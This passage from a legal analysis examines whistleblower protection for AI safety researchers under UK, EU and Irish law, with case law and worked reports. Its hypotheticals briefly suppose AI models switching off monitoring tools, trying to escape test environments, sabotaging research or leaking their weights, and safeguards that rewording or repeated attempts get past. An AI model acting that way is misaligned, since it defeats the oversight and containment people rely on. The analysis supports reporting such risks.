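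*Twist DX* shows how much the content of each communication can matter to a scientist's claim. Niall Armes ran a diagnostics company that Abbott Laboratories had acquired as part of a larger group. He feared that one of the group's tests for respiratory infections could pick up traces of earlier samples and give false results. Abbott's side accepted that he had raised the problem at a conference, but he based his claim on seven later communications. Mr Justice Linden held that six of them, as Armes had pleaded them, had no reasonable prospect of counting as qualifying disclosures. One was an email telling a research manager that she had "the black swan" in her sights, which Armes said referred to the contamination. In a phone call, he had argued for a second generation of devices without mentioning contamination himself. Several emails only chased for a reply.

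The seventh communication was a long email in which Armes explained the mechanism. Armes wrote that untrained users might not notice contamination, that it might distort 5% of tests, and that proving the machine was clean might take 100 runs, not a single clean run each morning. Linden let this part of the claim go to trial without deciding whether Armes was right.

In the Employment Appeal Tribunal case *Mrs L Capeling v TFX Group Ltd* (2026), a sales manager at a medical device company reported that contracts with some distributors were missing and that this put patients at risk. The report failed because she never explained how a missing contract could hurt a patient, and the tribunal was entitled to find that a general assertion of risk was not information.

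When AI safety staff say "The evals look terrible and we're about to cross a red line", a colleague may understand them, but the words may mean very little to a judge two years later. An opinion that the company is moving too fast does not qualify as information, but a finding that the model switched off a monitoring tool in four of 50 tests does.

### A belief can be reasonable and wrong

In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) a lecturer had reported what he believed was criminal incitement to religious hatred, which was not an offence at the time. The Court of Appeal held that he could still be protected, because the law requires only that a worker's belief be genuine and reasonable. The phrase "tends to show" also sets a lower standard than "shows", so the researcher does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. The employer's own view is irrelevant. In *Beatt v Croydon Health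 Services* (2017) the Court of Appeal held that an employer cannot escape liability by sincerely believing that the disclosure was unprotected.

What is reasonable depends partly on who is speaking. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg* (2012) the Employment Appeal Tribunal compared a surgeon with a layperson who hears that a healthy young man has died during a routine operation. The layperson might reasonably suspect a breach of duty, but the surgeon, whose opinion deserves more respect, should look at the records before giving it. Linden saw a possible conflict between *Korashi* and later Court of Appeal reasoning, and left the point open. In *Capeling* the tribunal applied *Korashi* against the sales manager, who should have known that the company's standard terms covered distributors without a written contract.

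As with the surgeon, a tribunal will take an AI safety researcher's reading of the test results seriously, but will expect the researcher to have read all of them. The belief must also stay reasonable as the evidence changes. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes the case of an underwriter who challenged an insurance claim of more than US$50 million over a failed oil well, and warns that a specialist's belief can stop being reasonable. If the developer repairs the safeguards and a sound retest finds a failure rate of 1%, a researcher who goes on reporting 30% will find it much harder to show that the belief is reasonable.

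### The public interest

Parliament added the public interest requirement in 2013, mainly to stop workers from presenting private contract disputes as whistleblowing. The leading case is *Chesterton v Nurmohamed* (2017). Nurmohamed, a manager at an estate agency, said his employer had manipulated its accounts to reduce the commission of about 100 managers, including his own. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding that he could reasonably think his disclosure was in the public interest. It approved four factors as a useful guide: how many people the disclosure serves, what interests are at stake and how badly the wrongdoing affects them, what kind of wrongdoing it is (deliberate wrongdoing counts for more), and who the wrongdoer is. The government repeats these factors in *Whistleblowing*, its 2026 guidance for regulators.

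The researcher should pass this test easily. A model that helps people attack hospitals threatens the lives of strangers, management knows the test results, and the developer is a large company. *Chesterton* does not require the public interest to be the researcher's main motive, so a researcher who is also angry about a missed promotion can still qualify.

How a researcher presents a concern can affect whether the law protects them for raising it. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Ian Ritson v Milan Babic Architects Limited* (2024), an architect on furlough (paid leave under the government's Covid scheme) refused to work and texted his boss that breaking the rules might mean repaying the grant. He later said that he had been thinking of the taxpayer, but the tribunal did not believe him because the texts mentioned only his own position and the firm's. AI staff who want to persuade a chief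 executive may be tempted to write only about lawsuits and reputation, and a tribunal might then doubt that they had the public in mind. Irwin Mitchell's *How effective is the law at protecting whistleblowers?* (2025) reports that, according to government-commissioned research, people often misunderstand both "public interest" and "reasonable belief".

### A 5% chance of mass harm

Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that the release will lead to an attack that kills many people. That risk would be intolerable in most industries, but section 43B covers future events only if they are "likely".

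The main authority on the word "likely" is *Kraus v Penna* (2003). Kraus, a human resources consultant, warned a client that its planned redundancies could breach employment law, and the client stopped using him. He lost because, as Edwards explains in *Public interest disclosures*, "likely" requires more than a possibility or a risk. Personnel Today's *This week's case round-up* gives the threshold as "more probable than not". The Employment Appeal Tribunal applied the same standard in *Ritson*, where the architect feared only that his boss might ask colleagues to break the rules. *Babula* overruled another part of *Kraus*, on belief in a legal duty that does not exist, but left its reading of "likely" in place.

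A higher court could still lower the threshold. In 2009 the House of Lords read "likely" in disability discrimination law as "could well happen". A 5% chance would probably not meet even that test.

However, *Kraus* was about breach of a legal obligation. The paragraph on health and safety concerns whether anyone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". On one reading, injury or death must be more likely than not, so the researcher's 5% is too low. On the other, it only has to be more likely than not that people will be in danger, as a ferry's passengers are when it sails with its bow doors open, even if it arrives safely.

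The two readings can give very different probabilities, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the release has a 95% chance of going ahead, and there is a 90% chance that someone who wants to attack a hospital then makes at least ten attempts to get the model's help. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 97%, as before. The chance that an attacker gets usable help is therefore 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97, or about 83%. If such help leads to mass deaths in 6% of cases, the overall chance of mass deaths is about 5%. An attacker is therefore highly likely to get help that endangers patients, even though mass deaths are unlikely.

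The second reading fits the words better. The next paragraph of section 43B, on the environment, uses "damaged", which suggests that Parliament would have used similar wording here if it had meant to require actual harm. *Bailey v Rolls-Royce (1971) Limited* also supports this reading. The Court of Appeal held in that case in 1984 that a clear risk of injury was not enough to breach a rule against making anyone lift a load "likely to cause injury". Section 43B, however, is about endangerment, and "endangered" ordinarily means exposed to a clear risk of injury. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes a similar view. Its staff guidance, *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers*, notes that this category "includes risks".

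The first reading also has strange results. It would protect a worker who reports a 51% chance that one customer will sprain a wrist, but not one who reports a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths, which is 50 deaths on average. It would also protect a researcher who reasonably but wrongly put the chance of disaster at 60%, but not a better-informed colleague who put it at 5%.

An employer could answer that the second reading has no natural limit, since almost every product endangers someone slightly. A tribunal would probably require more than a fanciful risk, but nobody can say where between 5% and one in a billion it would draw the line. No appeal decision appears to have settled which reading is right. *Twist DX* does not, although Armes's email also used a figure of 5%, because he was describing how often a test might go wrong. Over 100 tests, a 5% error rate has a 99% chance of producing at least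 one error, so his report could satisfy either reading, but a 5% chance of a single catastrophe is a harder case.

If the second reading is correct, British law is generous by American standards. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the think tank LawAI, examined California's SB 53 while it was still a bill. The version it describes protected reports of a "critical risk", defined as a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, through one of four listed routes. A worker who knew that a model gave excellent advice on conventional bombs might have had no protection. PIDA requires only that "any individual" be in danger, by whatever route.

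As an employee, the London researcher can also fall back on section 100 of the 1996 Act, which Armes relied on too. It makes a dismissal unfair if the employee was dismissed for telling the employer about work-related circumstances that they reasonably believed were "harmful or potentially harmful to health or safety". Because the circumstances need only be "potentially" harmful, the researcher avoids the argument about likelihood. But the section applies only if the workplace has no safety representative or committee, or if the employee could not reasonably have gone through them. It also does not cover reports to a regulator.

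### Legal obligations that an unsafe release could breach

A researcher can also overcome the difficulty posed by *Kraus* if the law forbids the company to expose people to a risk. The company breaks such a law as soon as the exposure begins, whether or not anyone is hurt, so the researcher has to show only that the release is probable. The release date that management has already set is evidence that it is.

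Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to run their business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people outside their workforce to health or safety risks. Breach is a crime. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution did not have to prove that any bacteria had reached the street, because a possibility of danger was enough. The House of Lords added in *R v Chargot* (2008) that the Act does not cover trivial or fanciful risks. The section applies well beyond factories. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under it over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man.

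No court appears to have applied section 3 to the release of an AI model. A developer could argue that the section covers how it runs its business and not what customers do with its product, that the danger comes from criminals, or that better safeguards were not reasonably practicable. That last argument is weak if three more months of work would have fixed the problem. The researcher does not need to rebut these arguments, because after *Babula* a reasonable belief that section 3 applies is enough. Linden held in *Twist DX* that a worker need not name the law, though naming it makes the worker's belief easier to prove.

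Other laws suit particular kinds of failure:

- **Data protection.** Companies must keep personal data secure and assess high-risk uses before they begin. This fits a model that reveals medical records from its training data. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006) a teacher had warned that his school's computer system was insecure. The Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that this pointed to a likely breach of a legal obligation, although he had named no law. (He lost in the end, because the school had disciplined him for breaking into the system to prove his point.) Data protection has little to say about a model that is merely good at planning attacks.
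- **Online safety.** As Parliament passed it in 2023, the Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services on which users encounter each other's content. It can apply to a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share what they make, but a model that only answers one person in private may fall outside it.
- **Product safety.** British consumer product rules grew up around physical goods. They suit an AI system inside a toy better than a chatbot sold on its own. Medical device rules expressly cover some software.
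- **Misleading statements.** A company may commit fraud if it dishonestly makes a false statement for gain, and separate rules forbid misleading consumers and investors. If the developer tells hospitals that its safeguards work while its own tests show a 30% failure rate, the researcher can report the statement as well as the model.

The paragraph on crime does not specify who must commit the offence, and in *Hibbins v Hesters Way Neighbourhood Project* (2008) the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that wrongdoing by someone other than the employer counts. A researcher who reasonably believes that a user will probably commit a computer crime with the model's help could therefore rely on that crime. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes it an offence to supply a program while believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. Prosecuting a developer under that section for releasing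 a general-purpose model would be novel, and other general-purpose tools, such as laptops, also help some criminals, so the researcher would need evidence about this model in particular.

Finally, a manager who deletes the failed tests or orders staff to leave them out of a report may be deliberately concealing information. Concealment is a separate wrong under section 43B, but only if the hidden information tends to show one of the other wrongs listed there.

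### Obligations under foreign law

Under section 43B(2), it does not matter where the wrongdoing happens or which country's law applies to it. Armes relied almost entirely on American food and drug law, and the tribunal treated that as unremarkable. A London worker can therefore use PIDA to report a breach of the EU AI Act, such as a developer of one of the most powerful models failing to assess and reduce serious risks. The invented developer is about to release its model in the EU, so it will have to comply with the Act there.

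California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, may matter just as much. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those whose annual revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it.

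The foreign law must bind someone. If SB 53 binds only the Californian parent of a London company, the researcher can report the parent's breach, because section 43B refers to any "person" who fails to comply with an obligation. The report should then say which company the researcher means. Section 43B(2) lets a British tribunal take account of a breach of Californian or EU law, but it does not give the researcher whistleblower rights in California or the EU.

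### Voluntary safety frameworks

The hypothetical developer is going ahead with the release even though its safety framework forbids it. In the UK, this does not in itself breach a legal obligation, because a company can usually change or ignore a policy it has published.

In the closest precedent, Marks & Spencer planned to make its redundancy terms less generous, and an employee called Goode objected to his manager and then told *The Times*. According to Employment Cases Update's *Goode v Marks & Spencer Plc*, the company argued that the terms were discretionary, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed that the message to the manager conveyed little beyond his disgust at the plan. A researcher who writes only "we are breaking our own framework" could fail in the same way. *Babula* may not help, because people who work in AI safety generally know that these frameworks are voluntary, so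 a mistaken belief that the law enforces them would be hard to call reasonable.

A framework can still become legally binding in other ways. A hospital's contract may require the developer to follow it, and contractual duties are legal obligations under section 43B. If the developer tells investors that it follows the framework when it does not, the statement may be unlawfully misleading. California's SB 53 also legally requires the companies it covers to follow their frameworks. A researcher at a large American developer's London office may therefore be able to report a broken promise as a breach of law, while a researcher at a small British company that made the same promise cannot.

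Even where none of this applies, the framework is good evidence. It shows that the developer decided, before it was under pressure to release, that a model above the threshold could do serious harm without working safeguards. The developer would therefore find it difficult to argue that the researcher's belief in the danger was unreasonable or, under section 3, that waiting for better safeguards was never practicable.

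### Two versions of the researcher's report

The researcher might send this:

> I'm really worried about the new model. The safeguards are nowhere near good enough and we're ignoring our own framework. If we ship this it could end in disaster, and the damage to our reputation would be enormous. Has anyone thought this through?

Or this:

> Between 9 and 13 November my team made 200 attempts to get the new model to help plan an attack on a hospital's computer network, and it gave usable help in 60 of them. On 12 November it also scored above the danger threshold in our safety framework, which forbids release without working safeguards. We still plan to release it in the UK and the EU on 7 December, with no further work on the safeguards. I have read the full test logs and know of no later results. I think that if we release the model as it is, someone who wants to attack a hospital will probably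 get usable help from it, and patients will be in danger from then on. I put the chance of an attack that kills many people at about 5%. I also believe the release would breach our legal duty not to expose the public to risk, and our duties under the EU AI Act. I am raising this to protect the public, and I am asking you to delay the release until new tests show that the safeguards work.

Both messages express the same fear, and the first might still qualify if the researcher sent it in reply to an email containing the test results. But the researcher would have to prove that context, perhaps years later and against witnesses who remember it differently. A reader who has never heard of the model can learn from the second message alone what the team did, what it found and when the danger will begin.

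The second message also gives the 5% estimate but doesn't rely on it. It separates the unlikely disaster from the danger to patients, which the researcher thinks probable, so it has a good chance of qualifying on the better reading of "endangered". If a tribunal prefers the stricter reading, the researcher can rely on the legal duties instead, because a release with a fixed date is probable. The first message says only that the release "could end in disaster", which is the kind of possibility that was not enough in Kraus. Like the architect's texts, it mentions harm only to the company.

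The sentence about the test logs is there to meet the standard in *Korashi*, and it has to be true. A researcher who has seen only a summary should say so and ask for the full logs. The disclosure need not include the prompts that defeated the safeguards, since the failure rate is enough to show the problem and the prompts could help an attacker.

If nobody replies, the researcher should repeat the facts or attach the original message when following up. Armes's later emails asked for a reply without restating the problem, and Linden found no qualifying information in them.

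## What can be reported under EU law

The Dublin engineer has read the same test logs as the London researcher and could send the same message. Under PIDA, the danger to patients is a large part of the case for protecting that message, but under the Directive the message must also identify a breach of a covered EU rule. Irish law relaxes this requirement considerably, but an engineer in a country that has enacted only the EU minimum would have to meet it in full.

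### The ten areas and the annex

Article 2 of *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* mainly covers breaches of EU acts listed in its annex. The acts fall into ten areas: public procurement, financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food and animal welfare, public health, consumer protection, and privacy together with the security of networks and information systems. Article 2 also covers breaches that affect the EU's finances, such as fraud against its budget, and breaches relating to the internal market, including breaches of competition and state aid rules.

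In a note on the final compromise text, the Council of the European Union (2019) called the annex "an exhaustive list". Although product safety is one of the ten areas, a new product safety law therefore does not come under that heading until the EU adds it to the annex. The EU has already added the Digital Markets Act and EU rules on crypto-assets to the annex.

### What counts as information on a breach

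Under Article 5, a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a covered rule, even if the conduct is lawful. For example, a rule might apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If a company split its records of one training run in two so that each half fell below the limit, its staff could report it for defeating the rule's purpose, even if the rule's wording allowed this.

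The Directive protects reports of breaches and of attempts to conceal them, whether based on known facts or reasonable suspicions. It also protects reports of breaches that have not happened yet, but only if they are "very likely to occur", which is a stricter test than PIDA's "likely".

As with PIDA's item on legal obligations, however, the worker has to show that the breach, such as an unlawful release, is very likely. They do not have to show that resulting harm, such as deaths, is also very likely.

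Article 6 requires the person to have had reasonable grounds to believe, at the time of reporting, that the information was true and within the Directive's scope. As in Britain after *Babula*, a worker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake remains protected. The Directive has no separate public interest test, and its recitals make the worker's motives irrelevant. They also exclude unsubstantiated rumours and information that is already fully public.

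### AI reports before and after 2 August 2026

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons*, provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of those who report them. The article took effect on 2 August 2026.

Until that date the Directive did not automatically protect a report about the AI Act, as Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, explains. People who used the AI Office's reporting tool, which opened in November 2025, had to rely mainly on confidentiality. To have a legal claim as well, they needed to connect their concern to an older rule in the annex:

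- **Product safety.** An employee of a toy company could report that a talking doll encourages children to play with matches. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, argued in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that product safety rules might already cover some concerns about AI. They fit an AI system inside a physical product better than a model that customers use over the internet.
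- **Consumer protection.** The annex includes the directive on unfair commercial practices, which forbids misleading consumers. It suits a company that advertises safeguards it knows do not work.
- **Data protection.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a chatbot that reveals patients' records from its training data.
- **Network security.** Staff at a cloud company could report that it has left a known weakness in the servers that run a model.

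These rules are still useful because they apply to models of any size and do not exclude AI research. Anyone who reported an AI Act infringement before August 2026 and still fears retaliation would be wise to report it again, since the Directive may not cover the earlier report.

### Whether Article 87 binds a private employer

An EU directive requires member states to change their laws. It does not by itself impose duties on a private company, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *Marshall* (1986) and *Faccini Dori* (1994). A regulation applies directly to companies as well as to governments. Article 87 is part of a regulation but only refers to a directive, so it is unclear whether an employee can use it against a private employer if the member state has not yet updated its law.

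An employee could argue that Article 87 has made the Directive's ban on retaliation part of the AI Act. Regulations can create rights between private parties. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a grower could sue a competitor in a civil court to make it comply with EU rules on fruit quality. If the same reasoning applies here, the ban has bound every AI company in the EU since 2 August 2026.

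The employer would reply that the ban is an instruction to governments. Article 19 of the Directive requires member states to take "the necessary measures to prohibit" retaliation, and extending it to the AI Act adds to governments' duties without imposing any on the employer. In *Monte Arcosu* (2001), the court held that individuals could not rely on parts of a regulation that left member states a choice about how to apply them. The Directive leaves many such choices, including the penalties for retaliation and much of the procedure for claiming a remedy.

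The history of the Directive's annex also favours the employer. The Digital Markets Act contains a sentence much like Article 87 of the AI Act, but it also amended the annex to include itself. The AI Act made no such amendment and is missing from the list of amending acts in the consolidated Directive of December 2024. When the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, it also changed two other regulations, but not the Directive.

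No court appears to have decided the point. The employer has the better argument on direct effect, because a ban on retaliation needs a court, a remedy and a time limit, and Article 87 provides none of them. But the employee may not need direct effect, because since *Marleasing* (1990) national courts have had to interpret national law in line with EU law as far as the national wording allows. If a national statute protects reports "within the scope of the Directive", a judge can easily read it as including the AI Act. That reading is much harder if the statute lists the covered acts by name and does not name the AI Act.

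An employee facing a closed list could also argue that violations of the AI Act are breaches "relating to the internal market", a category that many national laws copy. The Act's legal basis is the treaty article on harmonising national rules, and improving the internal market is one of its stated aims. But much of EU law has the same basis, so this reading would leave the annex with little purpose. It also conflicts with the Commission's view that reports about the AI Act had no automatic protection before August 2026.

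State employees are better placed, because they can rely on sufficiently precise parts of a directive against their employer. A private employee whom national law does not protect can sometimes claim damages from the government for not implementing EU law, but this is slow and does not restore the job. In a guide for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, Koivula and Koch warn that some countries might be late in extending their laws to the AI Act. They also cite a 2024 Commission report that found fault with several national laws, including their coverage of EU rules.

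### The AI Act duties that are in force

The usefulness of Article 87 depends on which duties someone can report a company for breaking. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when those duties apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to choose job applicants. According to the regulation's recitals, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. The new dates below for high-risk systems come from Goodwin's *EU AI Act transparency obligations now in force* (2026).

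| Rules | Apply from | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | An app manipulates vulnerable users into seriously harming themselves |
| Two new bans, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | A company sells an image generator with no adequate filter against them |
| Duties on all general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | A developer has no copyright policy |
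| Extra duties on models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | A developer releases a model without dealing with a serious risk it has found |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | A customer service chatbot poses as a human |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | None yet |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | None yet |

The rules on general-purpose models took effect a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, a report that one of these models lacks the required documents may not describe a breach, though the same report about a newer model would.

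According to the Commission's summary, as reported by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), all developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among the systemic risks.

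Someone worried about a dangerous model will usually need to rely on these extra duties, which are in Article 55. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. The developer of a smaller model that is unusually good at planning cyberattacks may have no Article 55 duties until the Commission designates the model. The developer must still write the documentation, but can meet that duty by describing the model accurately, even if the model is unsafe.

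Article 55 also sets no maximum failure rate, so the developer can claim that safeguards stopping 70% of attempts count as mitigation. A worker can give the regulator reason to doubt this by reporting that, at that rate, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

The new bans on sexual images are more precise about safeguards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that one covers realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Under the recitals, a provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for such images. It also breaks the ban if the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that account for the ways users might get round them. Test results showing that simple rewording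 defeats the filter are close to direct evidence of a breach. The AI Act has no equally specific ban on releasing a model that helps people attack hospitals.

### Research and unsafe training

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This protects a university laboratory, but a company that intends to sell a model cannot easily claim that the model is only for research.

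Article 2(8) is more useful to a commercial developer because it excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU laws still apply. The 2026 amendments follow the same approach. According to their recitals, the new bans should stop a company from selling or supplying a system that breaks the rules, but not from developing the technical ability to generate images.

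Suppose a developer trains a model that repeatedly tries to escape from its test environment, and management refuses to pay for better containment. An engineer who reports this is describing the company's conduct during development, which Article 2(8) seems to exclude.

Other parts of the AI Act suggest that the duties begin earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be before training ends. Under the recitals, developers should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which begins with the main training run according to the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The guidelines do not bind the courts and are hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). One way to reconcile them is to read the Act as requiring a developer that puts a model on the market to have managed its risks from the start of training. A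 developer that skipped that work would be in breach on the day of release. On that reading, the engineer can report the unsafe training if an EU release is very likely, but not if the company has no plan to release the model there.

The exclusion does not rule out a report about a planned release, even if all the evidence comes from pre-release tests. The Dublin engineer is reporting that the company is about to put a model on the EU market in breach of Article 55, not complaining about how it tested the model. The tests are evidence of that coming breach, and the Directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur.

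### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies often use their newest models internally before, or instead of, selling them. Such a model might sabotage research, leak its own weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone could use to run a copy) or attack outside systems. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the Directive will protect people who report risks that come only from internal use.

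Article 2(1) of the AI Act, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to a provider that places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes a company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing them on the market. A company that never sells a model can therefore argue that it has no Article 55 duties for that model.

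Recital 97 partly answers this argument, because it treats a model as placed on the market when the developer builds it into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. But the recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that books meeting rooms fits the exception, but one that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products probably does not, since the company could hardly provide the products without it. An internal model that only runs experiments on future models lies somewhere between these, and it may not be in service in the EU at all if only staff in California use it.

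Article 6 reduces the harm this uncertainty does to whistleblowers, because it requires reasonable grounds for believing that the information falls within scope. Where lawyers disagree about the scope, a careful worker can reasonably take the wider view. The worker's report should state the facts that support that view, such as where people use the model and which products depend on it.

The AI Act also excludes systems that a company supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A worker reporting concerns about such a project would have to rely on another EU rule or a broader national law. The exclusion does not cover sales of the same model to civilian customers.

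### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts. It sets out how developers can comply with their duties, including by having outsiders evaluate their most powerful models. PPC Land describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance, and Meta declined to sign it.

Under Article 55, a developer can demonstrate compliance by following the Code or by other adequate means, so departing from the Code is not in itself a breach of the AI Act, even for a company that has signed it. A worker who reports only that the company skipped the outside evaluation set out in the Code has described a broken promise by the company. If the worker adds that nobody else tested the model for the same danger, the report describes a probable failure to evaluate the model, which is a breach of the Act.

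Consumer law offers a second route, which was open before August 2026. Under the directive on unfair commercial practices, a company may be misleading consumers if it breaks a code it has told them it follows. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the false impression must be likely to affect what consumers choose to buy. This could cover a developer that advertises its chatbot as complying with the Code but ignores one of the Code's concrete requirements. It would not cover a vague promise to take safety seriously, or a claim made only to business customers.

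### Ireland's longer list

Several major technology companies have their European base in Ireland, as RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) notes. Irish whistleblowing law goes well beyond the EU minimum. The Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), in the revised text of October 2023, includes breaches of EU law among several "relevant wrongdoings". Most of these follow PIDA's list, including danger to health or safety and failure to comply with any legal obligation other than one in the worker's own contract.

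That last item largely removes the uncertainty about Article 87. In *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for the Irish parliament, Lynch and Davis (2026) explain that the AI Act's obligations are already part of Irish law because an EU regulation applies directly. A company that breaks them is therefore failing to comply with a legal obligation, and Irish workers who report it have been protected since each obligation began to apply, not only from August 2026.

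The Irish definition of an EU "breach" is narrower and seems out of date. It refers to the Directive's annex, but the 2023 text defines the Directive as amended by a 2020 regulation, which would leave out later additions. The Irish parliament could have corrected this in the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026, which sets up the country's system for enforcing the AI Act. The Protected Disclosures Act is not among the four statutes that Lynch and Davis say the bill would amend. According to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), parliament passed the bill without amendment. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026) reports that the Irish Act has been in operation since 31 July.

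The old definition matters most if the Dublin engineer reports to an EU body such as the AI Office. Section 7B of the Irish Act protects such a report only if the worker has reasonable grounds to believe it falls within the Directive's scope. The company could argue that this means the Directive as it stood in 2020. The engineer could answer that the belief is reasonable, even if wrong, because Article 87 extends the Directive to the AI Act and the Commission tells workers so.

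In other respects the engineer's position is easier than the London researcher's. Irish law has no separate public interest test for these wrongs, and motive is irrelevant. If the company disputes that a disclosure is protected, under section 5(8) it is presumed to be protected until proven otherwise, which is the reverse of the British rule. The wording on danger to health and safety is the same as in PIDA, so the same argument could arise about a 5% chance of disaster. British decisions on the word "likely" may persuade an Irish court but do not bind it.

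Section 5(5) could deny protection to people who test AI for a living. It excludes any matter that the worker or the worker's employer has the function of detecting, investigating or prosecuting, unless the matter involves an act or omission by that employer. The exclusion does not affect the Dublin engineer, because the planned release is the employer's own act. The outside evaluator works for a firm whose business is finding faults in other companies' models, so the developer could argue that detecting failed safeguards is the firm's function. The evaluator has two good replies. The firm's job was to measure how a model behaves, not to detect breaches of the law. The Directive also contains no such exclusion, so an Irish court should read section 5(5) narrowly when the report concerns EU law. If the evaluator instead reports that the testing firm has softened its findings, the exclusion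 does not apply, because that is the employer's own act.

Ireland is now reviewing the Act. Loughlin (2026), in *Whistleblowers to be asked to share their views*, reported on 17 November that the review would look at how the system works in practice and that the public, including whistleblowers, would be able to comment. The 2022 amendments require the government to begin a review within five years, by July 2027, so it has started early. The Government of Ireland promises the results by 21 July 2028 on its *Protected Disclosures Act* page. Updating the definition of the Directive and exempting outside auditors from section 5(5) would both be short amendments.

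### Other national laws

French law may be wider still. Since 2022 it has covered any breach of EU law and "a threat or harm to the general interest", which could include a dangerous AI model that breaks no rule. Dutch law covers breaches of EU law and, where the public interest is at stake, dangers to public health or people's safety. In both countries a worker can report an AI Act infringement whether or not the annex includes it.

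Germany's 2023 statute instead largely lists what can be reported. The list covers all crimes, lesser offences against rules that protect life, health or employees' rights, and breaches of rules in specified fields. A German employee who wants to report a missing risk assessment has to show that it falls into one of these categories, and the outcome could then depend on the argument about Article 87.

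### Six reports

Irish law applies in the first case below. The others are assumed to arise in a country whose law recognises Article 87 but otherwise protects only what the Directive requires.

**Covered**

1. *The Dublin engineer.* The engineer can report the planned release as a danger to patients and a likely failure to comply with Article 55, provided that there are reasonable grounds to think the model has systemic risk. The report should therefore give the computing power that training used, if the engineer knows it, as well as the release date. Even if the model turns out to be below the threshold, the danger to patients remains on Ireland's list.
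2. *The image generator.* An employee reports on 5 December 2026 that customers can easily make realistic sexual images of real people, and that managers have rejected an effective filter. The ban has applied for three days. The outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and the missing filter is good evidence that the safeguards are inadequate.

**Arguable**

3. *The internal coding agent.* An unreleased model writes much of the code for a company's commercial products in the EU, and an engineer reports that managers have switched off its monitoring. If the model is essential to those products, Article 55 probably applies. The company will say that this is a purely internal process.
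4. *The skipped evaluation.* A company that has signed the Code releases a powerful model without the outside evaluation it promised. The employee has a good case if the company's own tests were also poor, and a weak one if it did equivalent work in another way.

**Not covered**

5. *The recruitment tool.* An employee reports that a system for ranking job applicants lacks the human oversight that the high-risk rules require. Those rules do not apply until December 2027, and the company has a year in which to comply, so a breach is not yet very likely. If the tool also misuses applicants' personal data, the employee can report that under the GDPR.
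6. *The research model.* A company trains a model purely for experiments, has no plan to release it or use it in any product, and keeps it in a badly secured test environment. An engineer who fears that it will escape can point to no AI Act duty, and the Directive does not protect a report of danger by itself. A colleague doing the same work in Dublin could report it under Irish law, on reasonable grounds for believing that the model is likely to endanger someone.

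## Reporting inside the company

The quickest way for any of the three to stop the release is to convince someone at the developer who can delay it. British and EU law both protect a worker who tries this, but only EU law generally requires the company to reply.

### Telling the employer in the UK

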